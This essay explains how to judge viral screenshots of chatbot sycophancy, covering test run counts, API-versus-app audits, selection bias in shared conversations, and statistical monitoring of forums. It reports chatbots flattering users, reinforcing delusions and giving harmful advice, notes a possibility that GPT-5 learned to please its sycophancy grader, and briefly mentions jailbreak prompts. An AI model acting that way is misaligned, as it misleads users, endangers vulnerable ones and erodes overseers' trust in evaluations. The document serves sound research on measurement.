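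Comparing two models on the same day shows whether one is more sycophantic, but not whether either has changed. According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, GPT-4o compared badly with OpenAI's o3 before the April update. Someone who first compared them during the last week of April could have blamed the update for a difference that already existed.

Blind scoring matters because people disagree about what counts as flattery. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants graded every reply. They agreed less on whether a reply was sycophantic (0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it referred the user to outside help (0.73). A rule about concrete features, such as whether the reply mentions a financial risk, should give more consistent scores than a general impression of flattery. The research assistants who ran the app conversations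 also graded them, so they knew which model they were judging.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a chatbot gives a sycophantic reply to a certain message with probability p, independently each time. The chance of seeing no sycophantic replies in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 30 runs produce none, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the p for which (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which is 9.5%. The tester can say that the rate is probably below 10%, but not that the behaviour has gone. After n runs with no sycophantic replies, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

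Rare behaviour takes many more runs to detect. If a chatbot gives a bad reply 1% of the time, 100 runs will produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. More than a third of careful testers who tried 100 times would find nothing. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. But someone who only wants a shocking screenshot has a good chance of getting one in an afternoon and can discard the other replies.

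Comparing two versions takes a separate calculation. Let p₁ and p₂ be their true rates and p̄ the average of the two. The standard approximation for the number of runs needed on each version is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are the same, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). For rates of 10% and 40%, the formula gives 31.5, so the tester needs 32 runs per version. Telling 10% from 20% takes 199 runs per version.

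If the old version gives 3 sycophantic replies in 32 runs and the new one gives 13, the tester can reasonably conclude that the versions respond differently to this message. A gap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time if both had the same underlying rate. The true rates remain uncertain, since 13 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 58%.

All these numbers apply to one wording. A chatbot might flatter Dana in 40% of replies about doorstops and never flatter someone who wants to open a bakery. Supporting a claim about business advice in general requires testing many different plans, not more runs of the doorstop message. Replies within a single conversation aren't independent, because each one influences the next. Kirgis and colleagues had 280 replies from each model in each setting, but rightly based their margins of error on the 14 conversations that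 contained them.

### Whether API tests match the app

Researchers usually automate their tests through the API because sending the same message hundreds of times by hand is tedious, but most people who post screenshots use the app. Kirgis and colleagues audited whether GPT-5 behaves alike in the API and in ChatGPT. OpenAI says the API version they tested points to the model currently used in ChatGPT.

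The researchers used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, possible mania or psychosis, and speculative ideas such as AI consciousness. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user and kept each conversation going for 20 turns. The researchers tested every opening on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. In the app, research assistants copied the messages across by hand and used temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next.

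The two assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply by rating the strength of every instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. One reply could contain several instances. The table gives the assistants' average score per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (overt praise) | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
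| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

The API and the app gave similar results on overt praise, and the small gap for GPT-4o was well within the margin of error. On delusion reinforcement, GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high through the API. It also referred users to outside help about 40 times as much in the app. For GPT-5, the differences were smaller and mostly in the opposite direction, with slightly more harmful behaviour in the app. A tester therefore can't estimate the app's behaviour by applying a fixed correction to an API result.

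The difference between the models is clearer. In the app, GPT-5's sycophancy score was less than half of GPT-4o's. Kirgis and colleagues say GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, but its score of 0.78 is weighted by strength, so the number of separate instances may be lower.

The audit is itself staged. The researchers told Kimi K2 to play a trusting person who could be led into delusional thinking, and they acknowledge that they didn't calibrate this simulated user against real conversations. They also couldn't test memory. The scores are useful for comparing models and interfaces under pressure, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter these behaviours.

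The agreement on overt praise may not extend to other forms of sycophancy, since Klem and Peters found a clear gap between ChatGPT's app and API when they used a broader definition. Syco-bench restores part of the app's context by running its tests both with and without the system prompt from each company's web interface, but the app may also have its own safety filters and may switch between models. Testers can use the API to find which wordings deserve attention, and should then repeat those in the app where the original exchange took place.

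## Estimating how common the behaviour is from posts chosen for effect

Confirming that an exchange took place, or even reproducing it, doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter the same behaviour. Estimating that would also require counting the exchanges that went well, which few people post.

### Why a count of posts can't reveal prevalence

The number of posts about a behaviour depends on three quantities:

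expected posts = relevant exchanges × prevalence × posting rate

The posting rate is the probability that someone who sees the behaviour publishes it. The table compares two faults over one week, using invented figures.

| | Rare fault, eager posters | Common fault, reluctant posters |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant exchanges | 500 million | 500 million |
| Prevalence | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Exchanges with the fault | 5,000 | 500,000 |
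| Posting rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected posts | 50 | 50 |

The second fault is 100 times as common as the first, but a reader would see about 50 posts either way. The number of posts depends only on how common a fault is multiplied by the share of cases people post, so a more careful count can't separate those two factors.

Fifty genuine posts about different exchanges show that the fault occurred at least 50 times. That makes its prevalence at least 1 in 10 million, a minimum too low to settle any practical argument. Estimating the actual prevalence would require measuring the posting rate, perhaps by asking a random sample of users whether they had received such a reply and whether they had posted it. If the measured rate were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the 50 posts would imply a prevalence between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

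Ranking faults by how many posts they attract is just as risky. Suppose a chatbot overpraises a poem in 1 exchange in 100, and one in a million recipients posts about it. Suppose it also tells someone to stop taking medication in 1 exchange in a million, and one in ten recipients posts about that. In 500 million exchanges, the flattery leads to 5 posts and the medical advice to 50, although the flattery is 10,000 times as common.

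### How a reply reaches a stranger's feed

Selection starts with what people type. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who let them record the conversations, and published about a million of them. Some users pasted in jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing material it should refuse. Many of these were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times, including 3,903 uses of a single prompt by only 211 people.

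A prompt that produces absurd flattery could spread in the same way as jailbreak prompts, which aim for forbidden content. If thousands of people copy it, screenshots of the result will multiply even though the chatbot's replies to everyone else haven't changed.

Chatbots also seem more likely to be sycophantic when users argue with them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% where the user didn't. Someone who keeps objecting is therefore more likely to get a sycophantic reply to post.

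Before posting a screenshot, a user has to notice the sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. The vast majority couldn't tell the two styles apart, and one participant explained that people absorbed in a task don't notice. People do much better when someone asks them to look. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who rated chatbots on a sycophancy questionnaire scored the highly sycophantic ones 2.32 standard deviations above the others, a very large difference. Users therefore probably post a smaller share of subtle cases than of blatant ones, and a survey of users would miss the subtle cases too.

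Next, the user chooses which reply to keep and where to crop it. Dana posted one reply out of nine. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) extracted dialogue from screenshots posted on Reddit forums about companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. The typical screenshot contained only five turns, counting both sides.

Many people who notice sycophancy don't want to complain about it. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who defended ChatGPT's affirming manner, including one who wrote as a mental health professional. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations found rare cases in which Claude undermined people's ability to make decisions, and those people initially rated the conversations positively. The users most harmed by sycophancy may therefore be among the least likely to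 post a complaint while it is happening.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found novelty and strong emotion make people more likely to post. The study covers 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and treats each one as a sign of what its writer considered worth posting about. Among requests for help, the share asking for guidance or how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share reporting that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%.

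Posts about particular uses, such as programming, also became rarer. Dai and colleagues suggest that these uses had become routine, though they add that people may have moved to specialist forums. Either way, a use can remain common while posts about it decline. Posts about sycophancy could decline in the same way once everyone expects chatbots to flatter and no longer finds new examples worth sharing.

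Readers decide which posts spread, and they often share or upvote alarming ones because they find them funny. When Chu and colleagues examined replies to screenshots containing violent, sexual or otherwise harmful dialogue, the most prominent theme was humour and entertainment, which accounted for over a quarter of the topics they identified. Readers' choices can also affect the results of careful research. Dai and colleagues excluded posts with fewer than two comments to remove spam, and they gave extra weight to posts with more votes and comments when identifying the forum's main topics.

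Journalists then make their own selection. The Decoder began its headline with "Daddy", "Master" and "Guru", although it reported in the article that harmful cases were rare and that Anthropic considered the vast majority of such conversations productive. A headline about the typical conversation would have been duller but would have given readers a better idea of how people use Claude.

A mild preference for striking examples has a large effect when it applies at every stage. Suppose that 1 sycophantic reply in 100 is spectacular and the rest are mild. If a spectacular reply is twice as likely as a mild one to pass each of five stages, it is 32 times as likely to pass all five. Spectacular replies would then make up about 24% of the examples that readers see.

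### What collections of shared conversations leave out

Researchers who can't get a company's records sometimes study conversations that users have published. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to find shared links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and collected 142,808 conversations. They extracted the model version from the ChatGPT pages, although OpenAI's help pages don't say that a shared link preserves it. But users still chose which conversations to publish, and Yan and colleagues warn that people probably share the ones they consider appropriate or valuable.

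The figures for toxic language fit that warning. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, Zhao and colleagues' collection of recorded conversations. ShareGPT, an older collection, also consists of voluntarily shared conversations, but the software flagged only 0.16% of its user messages, about one-eighteenth of the ShareChat rate.

WildChat isn't a sample of ordinary use either. Its users knew researchers were recording them, which may have made some more careful. They also didn't need an account, and the anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to keep their use private. Of the user messages that software flagged as toxic, 88.5% were sexual. Yan and colleagues conclude that neither collection "constitutes a ground truth" and recommend using them together.

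Screenshots seem to be skewed in the opposite direction. Chu and colleagues found chatbot conversations in 39,554 of 107,033 images from companion forums and used an AI model to read the text, with about 90% accuracy. Moderation software scored 26.8% of the dialogues high for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm. The researchers warn that the collection over-represents extreme exchanges because people chose which excerpts to post, often because they were sensational. The 26.8% also isn't directly comparable with the rates for ShareChat and WildChat, because Chu and colleagues counted whole dialogues rather than single messages and studied apps that many people use for romantic role-play.

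Whether a collection of published conversations exaggerates or understates bad behaviour probably depends on why people shared them. Someone who sends a colleague a link to a useful answer will avoid embarrassing material, while someone who posts a screenshot to amuse strangers will look for it.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, tested whether the choice of chat collection affects the answer to a research question. They examined 489,283 chatbot answers from ShareChat and WildChat, each paired with the user's next message. When an answer contained something the user could check, they recorded whether the user accepted it, asked for support, or disputed it. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 30.3% of these cases in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

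When the chatbot displayed its reasoning, ShareChat users leaned towards disputing the answer, whereas WildChat users leaned towards asking for support. The decision to share can't fully explain the differences between the collections, because the ShareChat sample covered four chatbots and the WildChat sample only ChatGPT. The differences still matter for measuring sycophancy, because if Claude's tendency to give way under pressure is typical of chatbots, a collection with more disputes will contain more sycophancy, even if the chatbots behave identically in both.

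Even complete conversations can't show how common a behaviour is if the people who supply them are unusual. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs donated for a study of delusional conversations. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of its messages, for example by saying that an idea could become worth billions. In 3.6%, it claimed that other people admired the user. The researchers counted all the chatbot messages in the logs, so these percentages are rates for this group, but they can't be used to estimate what happens to a randomly chosen user.

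### Complaints about GPT-5 and ordinary use of ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less effusive model, and many users protested. Dai and colleagues identified 1,332 posts on the ChatGPT forum between 7 and 14 August that expressed hatred of a product version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or complained about missing conversations. At least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it.

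That share is far larger than emotional engagement's share of ordinary use. OpenAI's 2025 usage study classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social-emotional issues. (Dai and colleagues quote this figure as 1.9% in one place and 1.8% in another.) Per message, emotional use therefore generated about 23 times as many complaints as all other use.

Dai and colleagues interpret the gap as some evidence of how strongly this use affects people, or how strongly they feel it does. In a count of messages, a recipe request has the same weight as a conversation that helped someone through a bereavement. If people post about what matters to them, their complaints can show how important a use is to them, which usage figures don't measure.

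This interpretation is plausible, but part of the gap comes from comparing posts with messages. A person who relies on ChatGPT for emotional support may also use it all day for work. If 20% of users sent one emotional message in every ten and nobody else sent any, emotional messages would make up only 2% of the total. The complaints could then come from a fifth of users rather than a tiny minority with unusually strong feelings. The real proportion may be quite different, but we can't rule this out from the share of messages alone.

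The two studies also defined emotional use differently. Dai and colleagues included posts that criticised emotional limits on the models and posts that expressed grief over lost conversations. A post mourning a deleted novel could count even if its writer had never sought companionship from ChatGPT.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 was more likely to draw complaints from people attached to the older model, who lost what they valued, than from people who used ChatGPT to write code, who may have found GPT-5 as good or better. In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Casey Newton pointed to the strength of these bonds and argued that companies should give people several months to move between models. Some of the anger may have been about losing access without warning, and a slower transition might have produced fewer complaints from people who cared just as much.

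Dai and colleagues' other findings suggest that emotional use doesn't always lead to complaints. Across all three years, 3.0% of posts mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 6.6% of posts about companionship and only 1.0% of posts about therapy. This fits their view that people who treat ChatGPT as a companion are especially sensitive to changes in the model. The 30.5% therefore shouldn't be generalised to everyone who seeks emotional support from a chatbot.

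The complaints are therefore good evidence that the change mattered intensely to some people, but they don't show how many. People with strong feelings post more often, which can make a small group look large. To separate the group's size from the strength of its feelings, researchers could ask a random sample of users how they use ChatGPT and how much the loss of GPT-4o affected them.

### Measured rates of sycophancy

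AI companies can sample conversations without waiting for users to post them. The clearest published example is Anthropic's random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic filtered the sample for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations, and then used software to identify 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

Another Claude model judged whether Claude was willing to push back in each conversation, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. This method produced the 9% rate mentioned earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that the automated judge can make mistakes. The published rates are also slightly inconsistent. People pushed back in about 16% of conversations, and the sycophancy rates were 18% with pushback and 9%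 without it, which should average about 10%. The overall 9% is therefore best treated as approximate.

The rate depends heavily on which conversations are counted. Requests for personal guidance made up about 6% of the conversations, so sycophantic guidance appeared in about 0.5% of the whole sample. That isn't the overall rate of sycophancy, because Anthropic didn't look for it outside the guidance conversations, for example in excessive praise for essays or bad business plans. Conversations about relationships had a higher rate of sycophancy, 25%, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic cases despite making up 12% of requests for guidance.

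OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two kinds of sycophancy measurement. The first used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040, where lower is better. The second used a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was less prevalent in the main GPT-5 model than in the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

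The second measurement is closer to what someone judging a viral post needs, but OpenAI gave only the reduction during the test, not the rate before or after. A 69% fall could mean that sycophancy dropped from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%.

In October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for responding to people in distress. This measure overlaps with sycophancy when a chatbot validates a delusion, but it also covers other failures, such as not guiding someone towards real-world support.

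| Source | What the researchers measured | Where they looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations with sycophantic behaviour | 37,657 requests for personal guidance from Claude | 9% |
| OpenAI, fixed test | Sycophancy score | Messages that could elicit a bad response | 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model |
| OpenAI, live test | Change in prevalence | Random sample of ChatGPT replies | Down 69% for free users and 75% for paying users |
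| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | Messages attributing grand significance to the user | Donated logs of delusional conversations | 37.5% |
| Klem and Peters | Replies rated sycophantic | Prompts about personal conflicts in the ChatGPT app | 81.6% |

### Why the rates aren't comparable

Klem and Peters chose prompts about personal conflicts, where a chatbot has an obvious opportunity to take the user's side. Anthropic included questions about health, careers and money, many of which give the chatbot less to agree with. The table therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is nine times as sycophantic as Claude.

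The measured rate of sycophancy can depend on whether researchers count replies or conversations. If a chatbot gives a sycophantic reply 1% of the time, independently each time, the chance of at least one in a ten-reply conversation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. One researcher could truthfully report sycophancy in 1% of replies and another in 9.6% of conversations. Real replies within a conversation influence each other, so this formula alone can't convert one rate into the other.

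OpenAI's score of 0.145 may be an average of grades between 0 and 1 rather than a percentage. If so, the same score could come from a few extremely sycophantic replies or many mildly sycophantic ones, which would produce very different screenshots.

Sampling also affects the rates. Anthropic's filter for unique users keeps people who talk to Claude very often from dominating the results. In OpenAI's random sample of replies, someone who receives 100 replies a day is likely to appear far more often than someone who receives one. If heavy users get more flattery, perhaps because the chatbot has stored more information about them, OpenAI's method will give a higher rate.

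Definitions of sycophancy also differ. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* counts a reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said, as sycophancy. Under Anthropic's definition, the same summary might be harmless if Claude then disagreed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* measures uncritical agreement separately from obsequiousness and excitement. Its highly sycophantic chatbots scored about 2 points higher than the others on uncritical agreement in conversations about moral questions, but only about 1.5 points higher in personal ones, so the measured difference between two kinds of chatbot can depend on the topic.

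Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1% of conversations are sycophantic, and that a grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. It will report a rate of about 5.9%, and roughly five out of six of the conversations it flags will be acceptable. The choice of software can also make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues used two programs to look for toxic messages. One flagged 8.12% of user messages and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

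OpenAI grades its own models, and it used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If it tested the model with a similar grader, some of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning to score well with that grader. The reduction in sycophancy on live traffic is more persuasive than the result on the fixed test because the sample came from real use, but it would be more persuasive still if independent people had graded the replies.

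Some published results come from conversations selected for their faults. Anthropic tested its newer models on conversations that people had sent through its feedback button and in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new models part of each conversation as though they had written the earlier replies, which made it harder for them to change course. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The test is useful for comparing the two models under pressure, but either model's rate would greatly overstate how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.

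Readers can put a viral post in proportion by finding a rate for the same chatbot, kind of question and rough date. Dana's doorstop screenshot resembles one of Anthropic's own examples of sycophancy, in which Claude tells someone that quitting a job without a plan sounds right. In Anthropic's figures, the average rate for topics other than relationships is about 7%, which would be a reasonable starting point for a career question put to Claude in spring 2026. But that rate includes much milder cases than Dana's, and it can't be applied to ChatGPT or to someone who has told the chatbot never to discourage her.

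## Telling a change in the model from a change in what people post

A reader who can't work out how common a behaviour is may still be able to tell whether it has become more common. The number of posts equals relevant exchanges times prevalence times posting rate. If people use the chatbot equally in two periods, the number of exchanges cancels out when the reader divides one count by the other:

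posts after / posts before = (prevalence after / prevalence before) × (posting rate after / posting rate before)

Suppose 40 people post about flattery in the week before an update and 400 in the week after. If users who saw flattery were equally likely to post about it in both weeks, it became ten times as common. The reader can estimate this increase without knowing whether flattery rose from 1 exchange in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 or from 1% to 10%. The reader also doesn't need to know the posting rate, only roughly how much it changed.

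### A minimum for the real change

That last condition is hard to meet exactly, but a rough limit is enough. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out what we can learn from reports of harm when nobody knows precisely how people report. They studied databases where people report bad experiences with one system, such as a vaccine or a lender's software, and wanted to find groups that the system harms unusually often.

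Their method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. A group that makes up 10% of users and 17.5% of reports is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Part of that factor may come from the group's readiness to complain. To allow for this, they divide the probability that someone reports by the probability that someone suffers harm, and call the result the report-to-incidence ratio. If the group's ratio is at most b times the ratio for the whole population, and the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, then

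relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the population's rate. The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, over-representation equals the group's probability of reporting divided by the population's. That quotient is the relative risk multiplied by the group's excess in reporting, so dividing by the largest excess allowed leaves a minimum for the risk. In their example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25. The true relative risk is then at least 1.4, which means that the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

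Dai and colleagues tried the approach on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to fare worse, and needed only a fraction of the data originally used to find the problem.

The original proof covers groups of people, so applying the result to periods of time is an adaptation. The simplest version compares the week after a suspected change with the week before. If posts rose tenfold and the posting rate at most tripled, prevalence rose by a factor of at least 10/3, or about 3.3. The original formula would instead compare the second week with the average of both. With equal use in the two weeks, that ratio can never exceed 2, even if posts rose tenfold. The limit b must also allow for fakes, because the report-to-incidence ratio counts every report, true or false. If forgers and pranksters became busier in the second week, b must be larger.

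Dai and colleagues also give a formula for estimating the actual rate of harm from reports, but it requires the reporting rates of harmed and unharmed people in the group, each relative to the population's average. In their example, the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.5, its unharmed members report at the average rate, and its harmed members report at twice that rate. The formula then gives (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1), so at least half the group suffered harm. If the harmed members had reported at five times the average rate, the answer would be (1.5 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 12.5%. Without such figures for chatbot users, a reader has a better chance of showing that the rate of harm changed than of working out what it was.

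### How jokes, news and new users spoil the comparison

The adaptation is useful only if the reader can justify a limit on b. The posting rate for a chatbot's fault can multiply overnight because each post encourages others, whereas a difference between two groups in how readily they complain may last for years.

Once flattery becomes a joke format, people post gushing replies they would previously have ignored, and others try to get one. If the joke could make people as much as 20 times as likely to post a flattering reply, then flattery could have become half as common (10/20) even as posts increased tenfold. A news story can have the same effect, and may also lead people to search their old chats for examples that predate the update. A surge in posts doesn't show that flattery became more common if the likelihood of posting it could have risen by at least as much.

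In a three-year study of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, Dai and colleagues found that posts about letter-counting and syllable errors came mostly from a viral joke of asking how many r's there are in "strawberry". The surge in these posts is not evidence that ChatGPT had become worse at spelling.

The assumption that use stays constant can fail just as badly. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared Reddit posts before and after 35 model releases. They counted 119 suitable posts about DeepSeek's models in the 25 days before the company released R1 and 2,253 in the 25 days after, about 19 times as many. The share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points. Many of the complaints came from new users who ran into errors and outages when they tried R1. The posts show that demand had exceeded the company's capacity, but they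 give little evidence about whether the model's answers had changed.

Announcements can also change what people complain about. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest rise of any theme in the study. Rahimzadeh and colleagues read a sample and found that users were disappointed mainly about not yet having the voice and camera features they had seen demonstrated, rather than about the model's text.

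One partial check is to count posts about an unrelated fault in the same two weeks. If complaints about lost chats tripled while complaints about flattery rose tenfold, people were probably posting more about everything, and the higher posting rate could account for at least a threefold rise in flattery complaints. The check can't detect an increase specific to flattery, such as a running joke about it, so the effect of posting habits may be larger than threefold.

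It also helps to measure the share of posts that mention a topic instead of the number, as Dai and colleagues did for each day's posts, so that swings in total volume matter less. But a topic's share can fall just because people post more about other things. In the week of GPT-5's release, the forum had about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. If five posts a day had been about flattery throughout, their share would have fallen from 4% to 0.7%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and report that the movements in total volume didn't match the trends they found. Readers can spot the problem by looking at both the count and the share.

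### Signs that the model has changed

Some patterns in the content of the posts are more likely after a change in the model than after a change in what people choose to post, although either can produce them.

| Sign | Why a real change would produce it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Many users with no connection to each other | The new version answers all of them | They all saw the same viral post |
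| Unrelated prompts | The new version flatters people on many subjects | People are hunting for any example of a known joke |
| The same unusual wording | The new version has picked up a verbal habit | Posters copied a prompt or custom instruction that produces it |
| Onset soon after a release | The behaviour arrived with the new version | People test and discuss chatbots more in release weeks |
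| The old version behaves differently on the same prompts | Only the version differs | The settings also differed, or the tester made too few runs |

Repeat posters are less of a problem than they might seem, at least on the main ChatGPT forum. Its 137,154 posts came from 89,346 people, an average of about 1.5 each, and roughly half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. But posts from different people are weaker evidence of a change in the model if those people have seen the same viral post. The strongest evidence comes from communities that the viral post hadn't reached.

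Prompts and the wording of replies are more useful as evidence when considered together. If a chatbot says "You have just named what nobody else dares to name" to one person asking about a tax form, another asking about sourdough and a third drafting a wedding speech, the sentence is much more likely to be a habit of the model than if all three had sent the same message, provided the posters hadn't all adopted the same custom instructions. If the messages were identical, copying would be the obvious explanation.

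A surge in screenshots soon after a product change is weaker evidence that the model changed than it looks, because companies change their products so often. Dai and colleagues' timeline lists at least 17 OpenAI releases, updates and withdrawals between mid-January and mid-June 2025, or about one every nine days. A surge that began on a random date would often closely follow one of them.

A real deterioration can also follow a release without being caused by it. After Anthropic released Claude 4.1, the share of negative posts about its models rose by 6.4 points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues traced most of the shift to two other events: a performance fault that Anthropic acknowledged, which lasted from 28 to 31 August, and a weekly usage limit, announced about two weeks before the release and introduced about three weeks after it. Someone who compared only the totals before and after the release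 could easily have blamed the new model. Some users had also expected trouble from the start. As soon as the model came out, one advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic quietly made it worse. People who expect a decline will notice and post more faults even if nothing changes.

The last sign in the table is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on who decides to post. It is also the only one a reader can get by running their own tests, as long as the old version is still available.

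### Weighing a surge as evidence

A likelihood ratio puts these judgements on one scale. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The reader starts with the odds that the model has changed and multiplies:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that last week's update made a chatbot noticeably more flattering. The reader then opens the five latest posts that show an answer to a routine question, and all five answers are gushing. Perhaps 60% of such posts would show a gushing answer if the model had changed, and perhaps 20% would if it hadn't. These last two percentages are guesses about what people post, so they already allow for people's preference for striking examples.

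If the five posters acted independently, the probability of five gushing answers is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, after a change and 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, without one. The likelihood ratio is 243, so the odds become 243 to 19, or a probability of about 93% that the model has changed.

If the other four posters copied the first one's prompt and got the same result, their posts add no evidence. The ratio is then 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the reader should be only about 14% sure.

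In practice the reader rarely knows whether people copied each other. Even a modest suspicion has a drastic effect. With a 10% chance of copying, the calculation is:

- If the model changed: 0.9 × 0.0778 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.130
- If it didn't: 0.9 × 0.00032 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0203

If there is a one in ten chance that the answers were copied, the likelihood ratio falls from 243 to 6.4, and the reader should be about 25% sure that the model changed. Five independent gushing answers would be very rare without a change, so copying becomes the main rival explanation even at that probability.

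More posts of the same kind don't fix this. If the reader opened 50 posts and all of them showed the model gushing, the ratio would drop to about 3. Even the changed model is assumed to gush in only 60% of posts, so complete agreement among 50 points to copying. Checking whether the posters could have seen each other's posts is more useful. If that lowers the estimated chance of copying from 10% to 1%, the original five posts have a ratio of about 36, and the reader should be about 65% sure.

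A controlled test provides even stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a tester sent the same message 32 times to each version and got 3 sycophantic replies from the old one and 13 from the new one. That result is about 82 times as probable if the true rates are 10% and 40% as it is if both versions have a rate of 25%. The tester's runs don't depend on what strangers chose to post, so the reader can multiply this ratio by the 6.4 from the posts. A reader who started out 5% sure that the chatbot now answers this message differently would then be about 97% sure.

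The five signs in the table are harder to combine because they aren't independent. A surge soon after a release will tend to include many users and many prompts, since a lot of people are trying the product. Giving each sign its own ratio and multiplying all five would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

### Monitoring a forum day by day

The analysis so far begins after a reader notices a surge. Dai and colleagues also designed a way to watch for change continuously, without deciding in advance what to look for. They call it PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) and tested it on the same posts from the ChatGPT forum.

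Software first turns each post's title and text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns recurring features from these lists (64 features in the monitoring test) and describes each post with only a few of them. A language model reads examples and gives each feature a name, such as "login problems" or "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant".

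The first 16 weeks of posts, up to 23 March 2023, served as the baseline. After that, one test measured each day how well the features still described new posts. If the error rose more than 5% above its earlier level, the network learned a new set of features from all the posts so far. This happened only three times in more than two and a half years. Other tests tracked individual features selected by a person and raised an alert when one became at least 5% more common.

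Running a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on fresh data every day gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days. PuLSE avoids this problem with sequential tests, which stay valid however often someone checks the results.

The test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets every day that a feature's share of posts will be above a limit m. If the day's share is x and the stake is λ, a number between 0 and 1 that the software adjusts as it goes, the gambler's wealth changes by this factor:

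1 + λ(x − m)

If the feature hasn't risen above the limit, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 10 units is at most 1 in 10, even if the betting goes on forever. Dai and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm, so an alert on a single feature requires wealth of more than 10. Someone who watches three features has to split that risk among them, which raises the threshold for each to 30.

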